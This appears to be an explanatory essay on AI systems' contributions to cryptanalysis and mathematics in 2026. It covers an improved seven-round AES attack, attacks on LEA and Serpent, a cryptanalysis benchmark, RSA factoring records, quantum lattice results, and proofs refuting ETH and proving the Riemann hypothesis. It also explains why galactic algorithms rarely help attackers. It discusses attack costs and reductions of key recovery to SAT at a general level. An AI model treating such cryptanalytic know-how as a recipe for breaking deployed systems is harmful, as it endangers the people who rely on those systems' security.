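This result also cost about $100,000. The model's first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied to yield anything. A researcher replied that models tended to assume the task was impossible and needed a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. After the researcher switched the target to seven rounds, the model worked for three days with only three substantive messages from a person, all telling it to keep aiming high. It produced the central idea at the end of those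 three days and refined it over a few more.

Checking the attack took much longer, because nobody can run an attack that needs 2⁸⁹ operations. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month on it. They proved that the fingerprint never rejects the right key. They supported the claim that it almost always rejects wrong keys with a proof in Lean and exhaustive tests on small cases. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. At that size the attack is slower than trying every key, so the run served only as a test. To confirm the speedup, they timed the two basic operations of the old and new attacks.

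Green calls the result a modest improvement and doubts that anyone can say how real the speedup is, since it may depend on details that nobody has worked out. That seems a fair judgement of AES's security, which is essentially unchanged. The result is more impressive as a sign of what the model can do, because specialists had worked on this family of attacks for years and nobody had improved on the 2013 figure in thirteen years.

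### Smaller ciphers and a benchmark

Less famous ciphers were easier to attack. LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices and part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ operations. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, for which the published attack needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions. Gains against three other widely studied designs, Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, were less than tenfold.

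The LEA result is a far bigger advance than the AES one, probably because LEA has had so little attention. The attack breaks 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in an hour. The AES figures show that adding a single round can multiply the computation an attack needs by 2⁶⁰, so the time for 13 rounds is little guide to the time for all 24.

These are selected successes, so a benchmark better shows how often models succeed. CryptanalysisBench has 191 tasks, most of them based on schemes that entered NIST's contests and didn't win. The model reads a scheme's documentation and source code, then writes a program that must defeat the scheme in a formal game, for example by recovering a key held by a separate program. The benchmark checks each attack by rerunning it with fresh random numbers, so nobody has to judge an argument that the attack works.

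Fluri and colleagues tested five models on 191 cryptographic schemes. Of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, including SIKE, Mythos 5 broke the most, with 42, and GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, broke the fewest, with 32. When a model failed, it had usually identified the right weakness but run out of budget while turning it into code. The other 142 schemes have no known practical attack, and each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength.

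Some of these successes are less impressive than they sound. A model may remember a published attack, so the researchers read the records of successful runs and found that many attacks were rediscoveries or variants of known attacks. Others exploited gaps in a scheme's specification. The researchers also used a model to produce weakened versions of schemes, which sometimes introduced bugs that the tested models exploited.

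At least two findings seem to be new. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages, after only two queries. Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a post-quantum scheme. Reviewers had read the proof without catching the error, though careful formal checking might have caught it earlier.

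### Cheaper attacks on RSA

Two factoring records in September 2026 got a lot of attention but involved no new mathematics. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that on 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit challenge number, 862 bits long. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, who co-wrote the HAWK paper, factored an 896-bit number using Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The record before these two, 829 bits, had stood since 2020.

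Both runs used the number field sieve exactly as mathematicians had left it. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the first at about 13.5 GPU-years and $400,000. The AI's contribution was to write, adapt and tune software, which shortened the project by a factor of roughly four to eight. The second run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

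These figures fit the sieve formula given earlier. The formula implies that an 896-bit number needs about 2.6 times as much work as an 862-bit one, and the GPU time rose by a factor of about 2.2. A new mathematical idea would have caused a large departure from the formula.

By the same formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one. Based on the price of the first record, that would cost about $27 million, close to the $30 million that the *Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates. For a government, this is a practical break, meaning an attack that a real adversary can run against keys in use. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would take on the order of a hundred billion times as much work as the records did.

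Google DeepMind's findings, published in November, make 1,024-bit keys even easier to attack. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found one way to make forging signatures easier and another to make factoring easier. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that computing cost fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion queries. If each query is a request for a signature, a device answering a thousand per second would take about 46 days, and its owner might well notice the activity.

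A 3.5-fold saving removes less than two bits of security, but with keys this weak, it means more organisations can afford the attack.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. One presents a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice schemes. Unreleased versions of Claude produced the results.

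Many lattice schemes hide a secret in equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Then 4×3 + 7×5 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 13. The owner adds an error of 1 and publishes 4*x* + 7*y* ≈ 14. If the equations were exact, two of them would be enough to find the secret. With errors and several hundred unknowns, nobody knows a fast way to solve them. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, and solving it amounts to finding an unusually close point in a lattice.

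In an unstructured lattice the coefficients are unrelated, so 256 equations in 256 unknowns require 65,536 numbers. A structured lattice needs only 256, because each row is the previous one shifted by one place, and the number that wraps round to the front changes sign. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but the pattern might also help an attacker. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that until now the most practical attacks have ignored the pattern, and cryptographers have assumed that structured lattices are as hard to break as unstructured ones.

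The new algorithm uses the pattern. Two numbers determine its running time: *n*, the size of each structured block, and *k*, which measures how many blocks the scheme combines. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, gives the time as

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

where poly(*k*) stands for some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed, this growth is quasi-polynomial, which means faster than any fixed power of *n* but far slower than an exponential. As an illustration, set the polynomial to 1 and take logarithms to base 2. The cost is then 2⁶⁴ for *n* = 256, 2⁸¹ for *n* = 512 and 2¹⁰⁰ for *n* = 1,024. An exponential attack that also started at 2⁶⁴ would rise to 2¹²⁸ and then to 2²⁵⁶. Someone who relied on larger blocks for safety would therefore gain much less than they expected.

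But *k* is in the exponent too. As an invented example, if the polynomial were *k*³, then with *n* = 256 the attack would take 2⁵¹² operations for *k* = 2 and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ for *k* = 4. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards in question, keep *n* at 256 and raise *k* to increase security, which is the change that most weakens the new attack.

CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the two standards, on assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks require far fewer operations and are already impractical. The panel calls the scale "galactic", computer scientists' term for algorithms that outperform others only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever have. Ryan concludes that organisations using the standards don't need to do anything for now, but that cryptographers should reassess the strength of ML-KEM, ML-DSA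 and a third scheme, FN-DSA.

The result still matters because it shows that the pattern can help an attacker and gives others something to improve. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the dependence on *k*. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to attack. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in the two standards. One of them, ML-KEM, protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

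The results for unstructured lattices were encouraging. The three other papers strengthen the theoretical case for them, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them. Anthropic also found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. However, other researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to speed up such attacks on structured lattices slightly. CIRG considers these results meaningful evidence for unstructured schemes. The panel also wants AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems they could not break and how much effort they put into each.

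Anthropic published versions of its proofs in Lean, and AI models compared the formal statements with the wording of the papers. Formal proofs are especially useful in this field, where mistakes are common and hard to spot. In August 2026 Daniel Simon announced a much stronger result, a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records that by 15 August three other researchers had shown that no repair to the analysis could make the algorithm work. Requiring a formal proof would have stopped the claim before it caused concern.

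### What a mathematics-only system could have done

All these results came from general-purpose systems that could also read papers, write software and run experiments, though some results relied on those abilities much more than others.

| Result | What the work involved besides proof | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Reading papers, algebra experiments, attack code | Recover a HAWK-256 key |
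| Seven-round AES | Reading papers, many experiments, timing tests | Proofs, partly in Lean, and small-scale runs |
| Thirteen-round LEA | Attack code | Recover random keys |
| RSA records | Adapting software, running many GPUs | Multiply the factors |
| Quantum lattice algorithm | Nothing that the theorem itself depends on | Check the proof in Lean |

The lattice algorithm is the clearest evidence that a mathematics-only AI could do such work. It is a theorem about machines that nobody has built, so its discoverers could not have tested it by running it at full size. The RSA records provide no such evidence, because they used decades-old mathematics and the achievement was in engineering.

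HAWK is closer to the lattice case than it looks. Experiments in an algebra program are computations, so a mathematics-only AI could run them, and the papers the model read were mathematics papers. Without its name and purpose, breaking HAWK is a mathematical question: given a matrix *Q*, find a matrix *B* whose product with its own conjugate transpose is *Q*. A user could ask this without mentioning signatures. The system could return the algorithm, and any competent programmer could turn it into an attack.

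A system that could write proofs but not run computations would probably do worse. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cryptanalysis, argues that language models alone stall on serious problems, and that sustained work needs solvers, computing clusters and saved intermediate results that others can reproduce. The AES work supports this. The model's reasoning, as released by Anthropic (2026), begins with a survey of the available tools and earlier attacks. The idea behind the Möbius Bridge is pure algebra, but the model checked it by computation as well as by proof, and the idea would have saved no work without the later shortcuts. CryptanalysisBench is weaker evidence about a mathematics-only system, because its tasks supply source code and require a working program that queries a server.

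People also chose the targets. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) stresses that the model did not decide on its own to study AES or publish anything. The results are therefore limited evidence of what a machine can do alone, but someone who has the model can pick a target from a list of standards. The people involved did not need to be specialists either. The operator in the HAWK project was not an expert on lattices, and the person who ran the AES project mainly told the model not to give up.

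Such a holder would find it harder to know whether an answer was right. They could check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered a key, but checking the AES attack would have taken them a month, as it took Anthropic's researchers. Complete formal proofs would remove most of that work, though the holder would still have to confirm that the formal statement described the real cipher and that the attack needed little enough computation to run.

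## Why many great theorems give their holder nothing

Within a month in the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proved the Riemann hypothesis and showed that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. Mathematicians had worked on these questions for 27, 167 and 47 years. Yet a codebreaker who had learned all three results early and kept them secret would have gained nothing, because two of them provide no method of attack and the third provides one that requires too much computation to run.

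### From existence to method

A proof can establish that something exists without producing it. If *p* is an odd prime, then 2^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *p*. For the toy RSA key 3233, the power 2³²³² leaves a remainder of 1581, so 3233 is not prime and must have smaller factors. The calculation takes eleven squarings and three doublings, but it does not reveal the factors, 53 and 61. A laptop can do the same for a 2,048-bit key almost instantly without making the key any less secure.

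A proof can also show that an algorithm exists without providing it. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theorem about networks guarantees a fast test for whether a network can be arranged in space so that none of its loops forms a knot. The test checks for a finite list of forbidden patterns, but the theorem gives no way to find the list, so nobody could write the test down when the theorem was published.

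Even a complete algorithm may be useless, because computer scientists usually judge speed by how the number of steps grows with the input size, *n*, and leave out constant factors. By that measure, a method that takes 10¹⁰⁰ × *n* steps is faster than one that takes *n*² steps, but it takes fewer steps only when *n* exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. Such results, called asymptotic, describe what happens as *n* grows without limit and may imply nothing about the sizes in use. Galactic algorithms, like the quantum attack on lattices, are the extreme case. People were finding them long before AI did. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a way to multiply *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* steps, but it uses older methods for numbers with up to 2^(1729¹²) binary digits.

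*Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) traces the problem to 1965, when Jack Edmonds tried to define a "good" algorithm. Later theorists settled on polynomial running time, a standard that even an algorithm taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps meets. Edmonds had warned against a rigid criterion, pointing out that nobody could say how good the simplex method was in his sense, though it was among the best methods known for planning problems.

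### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* two-position switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The goal is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

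*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster method from 1985 that takes roughly 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.694*n*). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit. Their hypothesis is that, for some fixed number δ greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in fewer than 2^(δ*n*) steps.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm whose exponent, o(*n*), shrinks towards zero as a fraction of *n*, so for any δ > 0 it runs faster than 2^(δ*n*) once *n* is large enough. It also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether any exist. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, in 14 million tokens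 of output. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", Impagliazzo told 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, so he, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT helped prepare a clearer one.

Neither OpenAI's algorithm nor Anthropic's beats brute force on puzzles of any practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm stops trying every possibility. The version in the main text does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and an improved version in an appendix does so on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ (about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶) variables and clauses (the rules in the puzzle). For Anthropic's algorithm, Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports the company's own figure of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, which measures something slightly different,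 the point where the algorithm starts to beat brute force. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle that reached either company's threshold.

A modest constant can produce numbers like these. Suppose a method takes 2^(*C* × *n*/√log *n*) steps, with logarithms to base 2. It takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps only when √log *n* exceeds *C*, that is, when *n* exceeds 2^(*C*²). If *C* is 10, this threshold is 2¹⁰⁰. If *C* is 362, it is 2¹³¹⁰⁴⁴, close to Szeider's figure.

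The refutation still matters a great deal to theorists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems could not be solved quickly, but it matters much less to cryptographers. Encryption rests on problems other than 3-SAT, as Voss explains. An attacker can translate those problems into 3-SAT, but solving them that way would take too much computation.

To factor a key into two unknown 1,024-bit numbers using 3-SAT, an attacker would have to write out their multiplication as a formula. The method taught in school needs a variable for each pair of digits, or about a million in all. The number field sieve already factors the key in about 2¹¹⁷ steps, so a 3-SAT method would have to divide the exponent by about 9,000 to match it. For a million variables, dividing by √log *n* means dividing by only about 4.5. More compact ways of writing out the multiplication would help, but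 not nearly enough.

### The effect on structured lattices

The refutation is also the basis for the slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that CIRG mentions. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes one of them. ChatGPT wrote the paper, prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart.

The attack turns the equations with errors into a tensor network, a set of small tables joined wherever they share a variable. Adding up the products of the table entries over all values of the variables counts the solutions. A theorem in OpenAI's work gives a way to compute this sum slightly faster than going through every combination. For a network with *N* connections, the time is 2^(O(*N*/√log *N*)), where the O allows for a constant factor in the exponent.

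The structure of the lattice matters because the saving is so small. Structure lets *N* grow only in proportion to the number of unknowns, *n*, whereas an unstructured lattice would force the network to include all *n*² coefficients, adding far more work than the theorem saves. The attack also needs the errors to stay very small as *n* grows.

With 1,024 unknowns that are each 0 or 1, and errors with eight possible values, Smart's formulas require *N* to be about 5,120 for one set of equations. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the attack would take about 2¹⁴⁵⁹ steps, while trying every secret takes 2¹⁰²⁴. With that constant, the attack would become the faster method at around seven million unknowns. The real constant is much worse, and Smart concludes that the astronomical thresholds in the 3-SAT work rule out any practical size at which the attack would be worthwhile.

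### The Riemann hypothesis and prime numbers

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Many people expected the proof to threaten RSA because RSA keys are made from primes.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is only 38,263 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays small for larger numbers too, at no more than roughly the square root of the number.

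Knowing how many primes there are below a given number doesn't help with factoring. To factor 3233 by trial division, an attacker tests the primes up to its square root. A perfect formula would give the number of those primes, 16, without identifying which one divides 3233. Antipov likewise argues that the hypothesis describes the general distribution of primes, while a codebreaker needs the factors of one particular number.

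More generally, proving something most mathematicians already believed, such as the Riemann hypothesis, gives an attacker very little, because a program doesn't need a proof to run. If there had been a fast factoring method that worked only when the hypothesis was true, an attacker could have used it years ago and checked the answer by multiplying. A disproof, or a new technique inside the proof, is more likely to be useful.

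The nearest link to cryptography is a test for whether a number is prime, which Gary Miller published in 1976. It refines the remainder test used on 3233 above. Miller's test takes a base, such as 2, raises it to a power, squares the result repeatedly, and checks for a pattern that every prime must produce. If the pattern is missing, the number is composite. Some composites still pass with some bases. For example, 2047, which is 23 × 89, passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. Proving that a number is prime this way requires knowing how many bases are enough.

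The ordinary Riemann hypothesis is not enough here. For a given composite number, the bases that fail to expose it all have certain remainders. Proving that some small base lies outside them requires functions that weight numbers by remainder. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives a simple example, a Dirichlet L-function that assigns +1 to numbers that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4, and −1 to those that leave 3. The Riemann zeta function gives every number the same weight, so it cannot separate the remainders. The generalized hypothesis covers all the L-functions and implies that, for any composite *n*, some base below 2(ln *n*)² exposes it. For a 1,024-bit number, that means trying about a million bases.

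Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's release also proves the generalized version, so Miller's test is now proven to identify primes quickly. But Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena had already found a fast test in 2002 that needs no hypothesis, and working software uses neither test. It tries a few dozen random bases instead. Each base has at least a three in four chance of exposing a composite, so the chance that a composite passes 40 of them is at most 2⁻⁸⁰. In any case, people need to find primes when they make keys, not when they try to break them.

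### VP and VNP

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP and VNP are different, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have more terms, but the two still differ only in their signs. For the digits 1 to 9 in three rows, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

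The signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can use this step to turn many of the table's entries into zeros before multiplying anything out. The same step changes the permanent, and with the best known methods, the work of computing the permanent roughly doubles with each extra row.

VP consists, roughly, of the polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a modest number of additions and multiplications. VNP allows sums of such polynomials over exponentially many cases, and the permanent is among its hardest members. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's result for an *n* × *n* table. Any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

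2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

of them, for some constant *c*. This eventually outgrows every polynomial, though slowly. With *c* set to 1 and *n* = 1,024, it comes to about three million operations, or three for each entry in the table. The older lower bound, which 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) gives as *n*² log *n*, comes to ten million at that size if its own constant is also 1. So lower bounds can be galactic as well.

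An attacker can do nothing with this theorem, because it rules out a method instead of supplying one. Defenders also gain little, because common systems do not rely on the permanent being hard, and an attacker's computer can do more than add and multiply. It can work on the individual bits of a number, and Gil notes that this might still make permanents easy to compute. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) therefore warns against reading the result as a proof that P ≠ NP.

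### P versus NP and Levin's search

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to 新智元. Most people expect the answer to be P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not prove any cipher secure. Factoring might still be easy, since nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP. A problem can also be hard in the worst case while the examples a cryptosystem produces are easy. Merkle and Hellman built an early public-key scheme on the problem of choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total, which is as hard as anything in NP. Adi Shamir broke it in 1982 because the scheme's lists had a hidden pattern that lists in general do not have.

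If P = NP, every public-key scheme would be breakable in polynomial time, since an attacker can quickly check whether a guessed private key fits the public one. The one-time pad would survive. But the polynomial could be too large to be practical. It could also be unknown, and in that case a proof might leave attackers exactly where they are. An algorithm that Leonid Levin described in 1973 shows why. For factoring, it works like this:

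1. List every possible computer program, from the shortest up.
2. Run them all in turns. A program that is *L* bits long gets a share of 2^(−*L*) of the computer's time. (With a suitable code, the shares add up to no more than the whole.)
3. Whenever a program prints two numbers, multiply them. If the product is the key, stop.

Suppose a program of *L* bits on the list factors the key in *t* steps. Levin's search will then finish in roughly 2^*L* × *t* steps, plus the time spent checking. Since *L* doesn't depend on the key's length, 2^*L* is only a constant factor. So Levin's search, which a student could write in an afternoon, is already about as fast asymptotically as the best factoring algorithm that will ever exist, including one that nobody has discovered.

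Levin's search is also hopelessly slow in practice. A program of just 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, and the search's constant factor for that program is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a mathematics-only AI proved P = NP without giving an algorithm, its holder would learn that Levin's search breaks RSA in polynomial time, but the search would run no faster than before, and the holder would still need the program itself to gain anything.

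### When theory became practice in weeks

It would be a mistake to conclude that asymptotic advances can always wait. In 2013 one of them produced working attacks almost immediately.

The result concerned discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic, number systems whose elements are polynomials with coefficients from a small set, such as 0 and 1. Cryptographers had proposed several schemes using these fields. The usual attack collects relations between simple polynomials, much as the number field sieve collects relations between small primes. The slow part was finding polynomials that happened to split into simple factors.

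Antoine Joux and, independently, a team of Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel stopped leaving this to chance. They started from polynomials that always split. With remainders after division by 5, for example,

*x*⁵ − *x* = *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)

and replacing *x* with various fractions gives a large supply of others. They also described the field in a way that made a high power of *x* equal to something simple, which kept the other side of each relation small. Relations that had taken a long search now came almost free.

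In February 2013 Joux brought the exponent in the running time down from 1/3 to 1/4. By June, Barbulescu, Gaudry, Joux and Thomé had a quasi-polynomial method. The record computations came out alongside the theory:

| Date | Size of field | Who | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 923 bits | Hayashi and colleagues | 895,000 |
| 11 February 2013 | 1,778 bits | Joux | 220 |
| 22 March 2013 | 4,080 bits | Joux | 14,100 |
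| 11 April 2013 | 6,120 bits | Göloğlu and colleagues | 750 |
| 21 May 2013 | 6,168 bits | Joux | 550 |

The 2013 fields had a special form that suited the new methods, so the table makes progress look somewhat faster than it was. But the last computation still handled a field more than six times as long as the 2012 record, in less than a thousandth of the computing time. Anyone relying on fields of small characteristic had to switch to another system. Ordinary Diffie–Hellman was unaffected because it uses remainders after division by one enormous prime, and the polynomials that always split are far too large to use there.

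### Telling a useful result from a galactic one

The best evidence that a method is useful is a run that beats the old method at a size people can check. Joux had such a run in February 2013, and so did the researchers who recovered a HAWK-256 key. A galactic algorithm can't produce one, because at any size that fits in a computer it is either slower than the old method or uses the old method itself.

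When an attack takes too much computation to run, someone can still calculate the problem size at which it would start to beat existing methods. This can be done quickly. OpenAI's paper did not state the threshold, but Szeider's note, with a short Python script, appeared the day after the announcement. A holder could do the same calculation privately. The threshold has to be compared with the size of the target problem after any translation, such as a million variables for a 2,048-bit RSA key.

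Authors often choose wasteful constants to keep a proof simple, so a huge threshold can sometimes be lowered quickly. OpenAI's paper lowers its threshold from 2^(10¹⁰) in the main text to 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ in an appendix. But better constants would not make the 3-SAT method a useful attack on factoring, because a saving of √log *n* is too small even with a constant of 1. The quantum lattice algorithm is harder to dismiss, because nobody has shown that its huge resource requirements are unavoidable.

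Estimates of this kind can go out of date quickly. In 2013 Adj, Menezes, Oliveira and Rodríguez-Henríquez studied how the new discrete-logarithm algorithms affected some curves that cryptographers had rated at 128 bits of security. They found that the algorithms had no effect on one curve's security and reduced another's to about 95 bits. The next year Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel used a better representation of the fields to lower the estimate for the first curve to about 59 bits and break the second completely.

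## What faster optimization and search would be worth

The attack on HAWK works only on HAWK. A fast general method for search would be far more valuable, because people can rewrite scheduling, chip design, supply planning and key recovery as the same mathematical problem.

### One problem in many forms

Computer scientists call such a rewriting a reduction. Suppose an airbase has to service three aircraft, A, B and C, each in either the morning or the afternoon. Let *a* be true if A's turn comes in the morning and false if it comes in the afternoon, and define *b* and *c* the same way. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the base's constraints become rules:

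| Constraint | Rules |
|---|---|
| The hangar holds only two aircraft at a time | (¬*a* ∨ ¬*b* ∨ ¬*c*) and (*a* ∨ *b* ∨ *c*) |
| A and C need the same mechanic, who services one aircraft per half-day | (*a* ∨ *c*) and (¬*a* ∨ ¬*c*) |
| A spare part for C arrives at noon | ¬*c* |

The last rule puts C in the afternoon. A needs the same mechanic, so it has to go in the morning, and B can go at either time. If B needed that mechanic too, no setting would satisfy the rules, because one mechanic can't service three aircraft in two half-days.

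Finding a setting that satisfies every rule is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The 3-SAT puzzle described earlier is the version with three switches in each rule. A SAT solver can also find the cheapest schedule. The user asks whether any schedule costs less than $500,000, then asks about $250,000 if one does or $750,000 if none does, and keeps halving the range. If the lowest cost is below a million dollars, about 20 questions determine it to the dollar.

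The same trick works for any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. A circuit can carry out the check, and each part of the circuit becomes a few rules. For example, a gate whose output *z* is true exactly when *x* and *y* are both true becomes (¬*z* ∨ *x*), (¬*z* ∨ *y*) and (*z* ∨ ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*). The user then fixes the circuit's final output, and the solver searches for inputs that produce it. If the circuit encrypts a known message, and the output is the encrypted version that an eavesdropper intercepted, the missing input is the key.

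*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists software verification and checking that two circuits are equivalent among the existing uses of SAT. Verification shows how easily the same search can help both programmers and attackers. The solver searches for an input that makes a program misbehave. If no such input exists, the programmer has a guarantee. Otherwise, the search turns up a bug that the programmer can fix but an attacker may be able to exploit.

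### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two theorists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, described what life would be like in five possible worlds that differ in how hard such problems are. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* illustrates these worlds through a schoolteacher called Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems that Grouse can solve but Gauss can't.

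| World | Search problems | Grouse against Gauss | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy | Gauss solves everything | Almost none |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist but are hard to find | Grouse needs a long time to find a hard problem | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to make, but not with known answers | Gauss is stumped, and so is Grouse | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | Hard cases with known answers are easy to make | Grouse wins | Signatures, and ciphers with a key shared in advance |
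| Cryptomania | As in Minicrypt, and strangers can agree on a secret in public | Grouse wins, and can share the answers with everyone but Gauss | Public-key encryption too |

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania closest to the real world, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

Algorithmica is a hypothetical world in which P = NP or something just as useful holds. A chip designer there states what makes a layout good and gets the best possible one. A programmer describes the output without having to say how to compute it. Computers find proofs in roughly the time it takes to write them out, and learn a task from an expert's examples. But anyone can break any code, even one whose design is secret, given a few messages and their encrypted versions. Nobody can prove their identity over a network, so identification has to depend on something physical.

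Impagliazzo assumes that everyone in Algorithmica has the algorithm, and sets aside whether one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would be practical. A practical solver that only one party had would be more dangerous. That party would live in Algorithmica while everyone else kept sending secrets over networks and trusting signatures as if they lived in Cryptomania.

Even this holder couldn't plan a perfect war. A solver finds answers that a computer can check quickly, but checking a campaign plan means considering every reply an enemy might make, then every response to each reply. If P = NP, a program can handle any fixed number of these exchanges in polynomial time, though each one adds to the running time. If the number of exchanges has no fixed limit, nobody knows whether P = NP would help. The holder would also have to express the war as a formula, including facts about the enemy that mathematics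 can't supply.

### The last time planning became cheap

The nearest historical precedent is linear programming, a way of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. Suppose a large transport plane carries 3 tonnes and burns 2 units of fuel, and a small one carries 2 tonnes and burns 1. An air force has enough crews for 10 planes and 16 units of fuel. Flying only large planes moves 24 tonnes and flying only small ones moves 20, but flying 6 large and 4 small planes moves 26. On a graph, the limits enclose a region with straight edges, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the load keeps rising. Here it goes from no planes to 8 large ones, and then to 6 large and 4 small.

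Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, was the first to develop linear programming. After a plywood trust consulted him about how to divide wood among its machines, he proposed in 1939 that the same mathematics be used to plan production in general. Dantzig (1981) writes in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that the Soviet Union neglected the proposal and that Kantorovich's paper became known in the West only in 1959.

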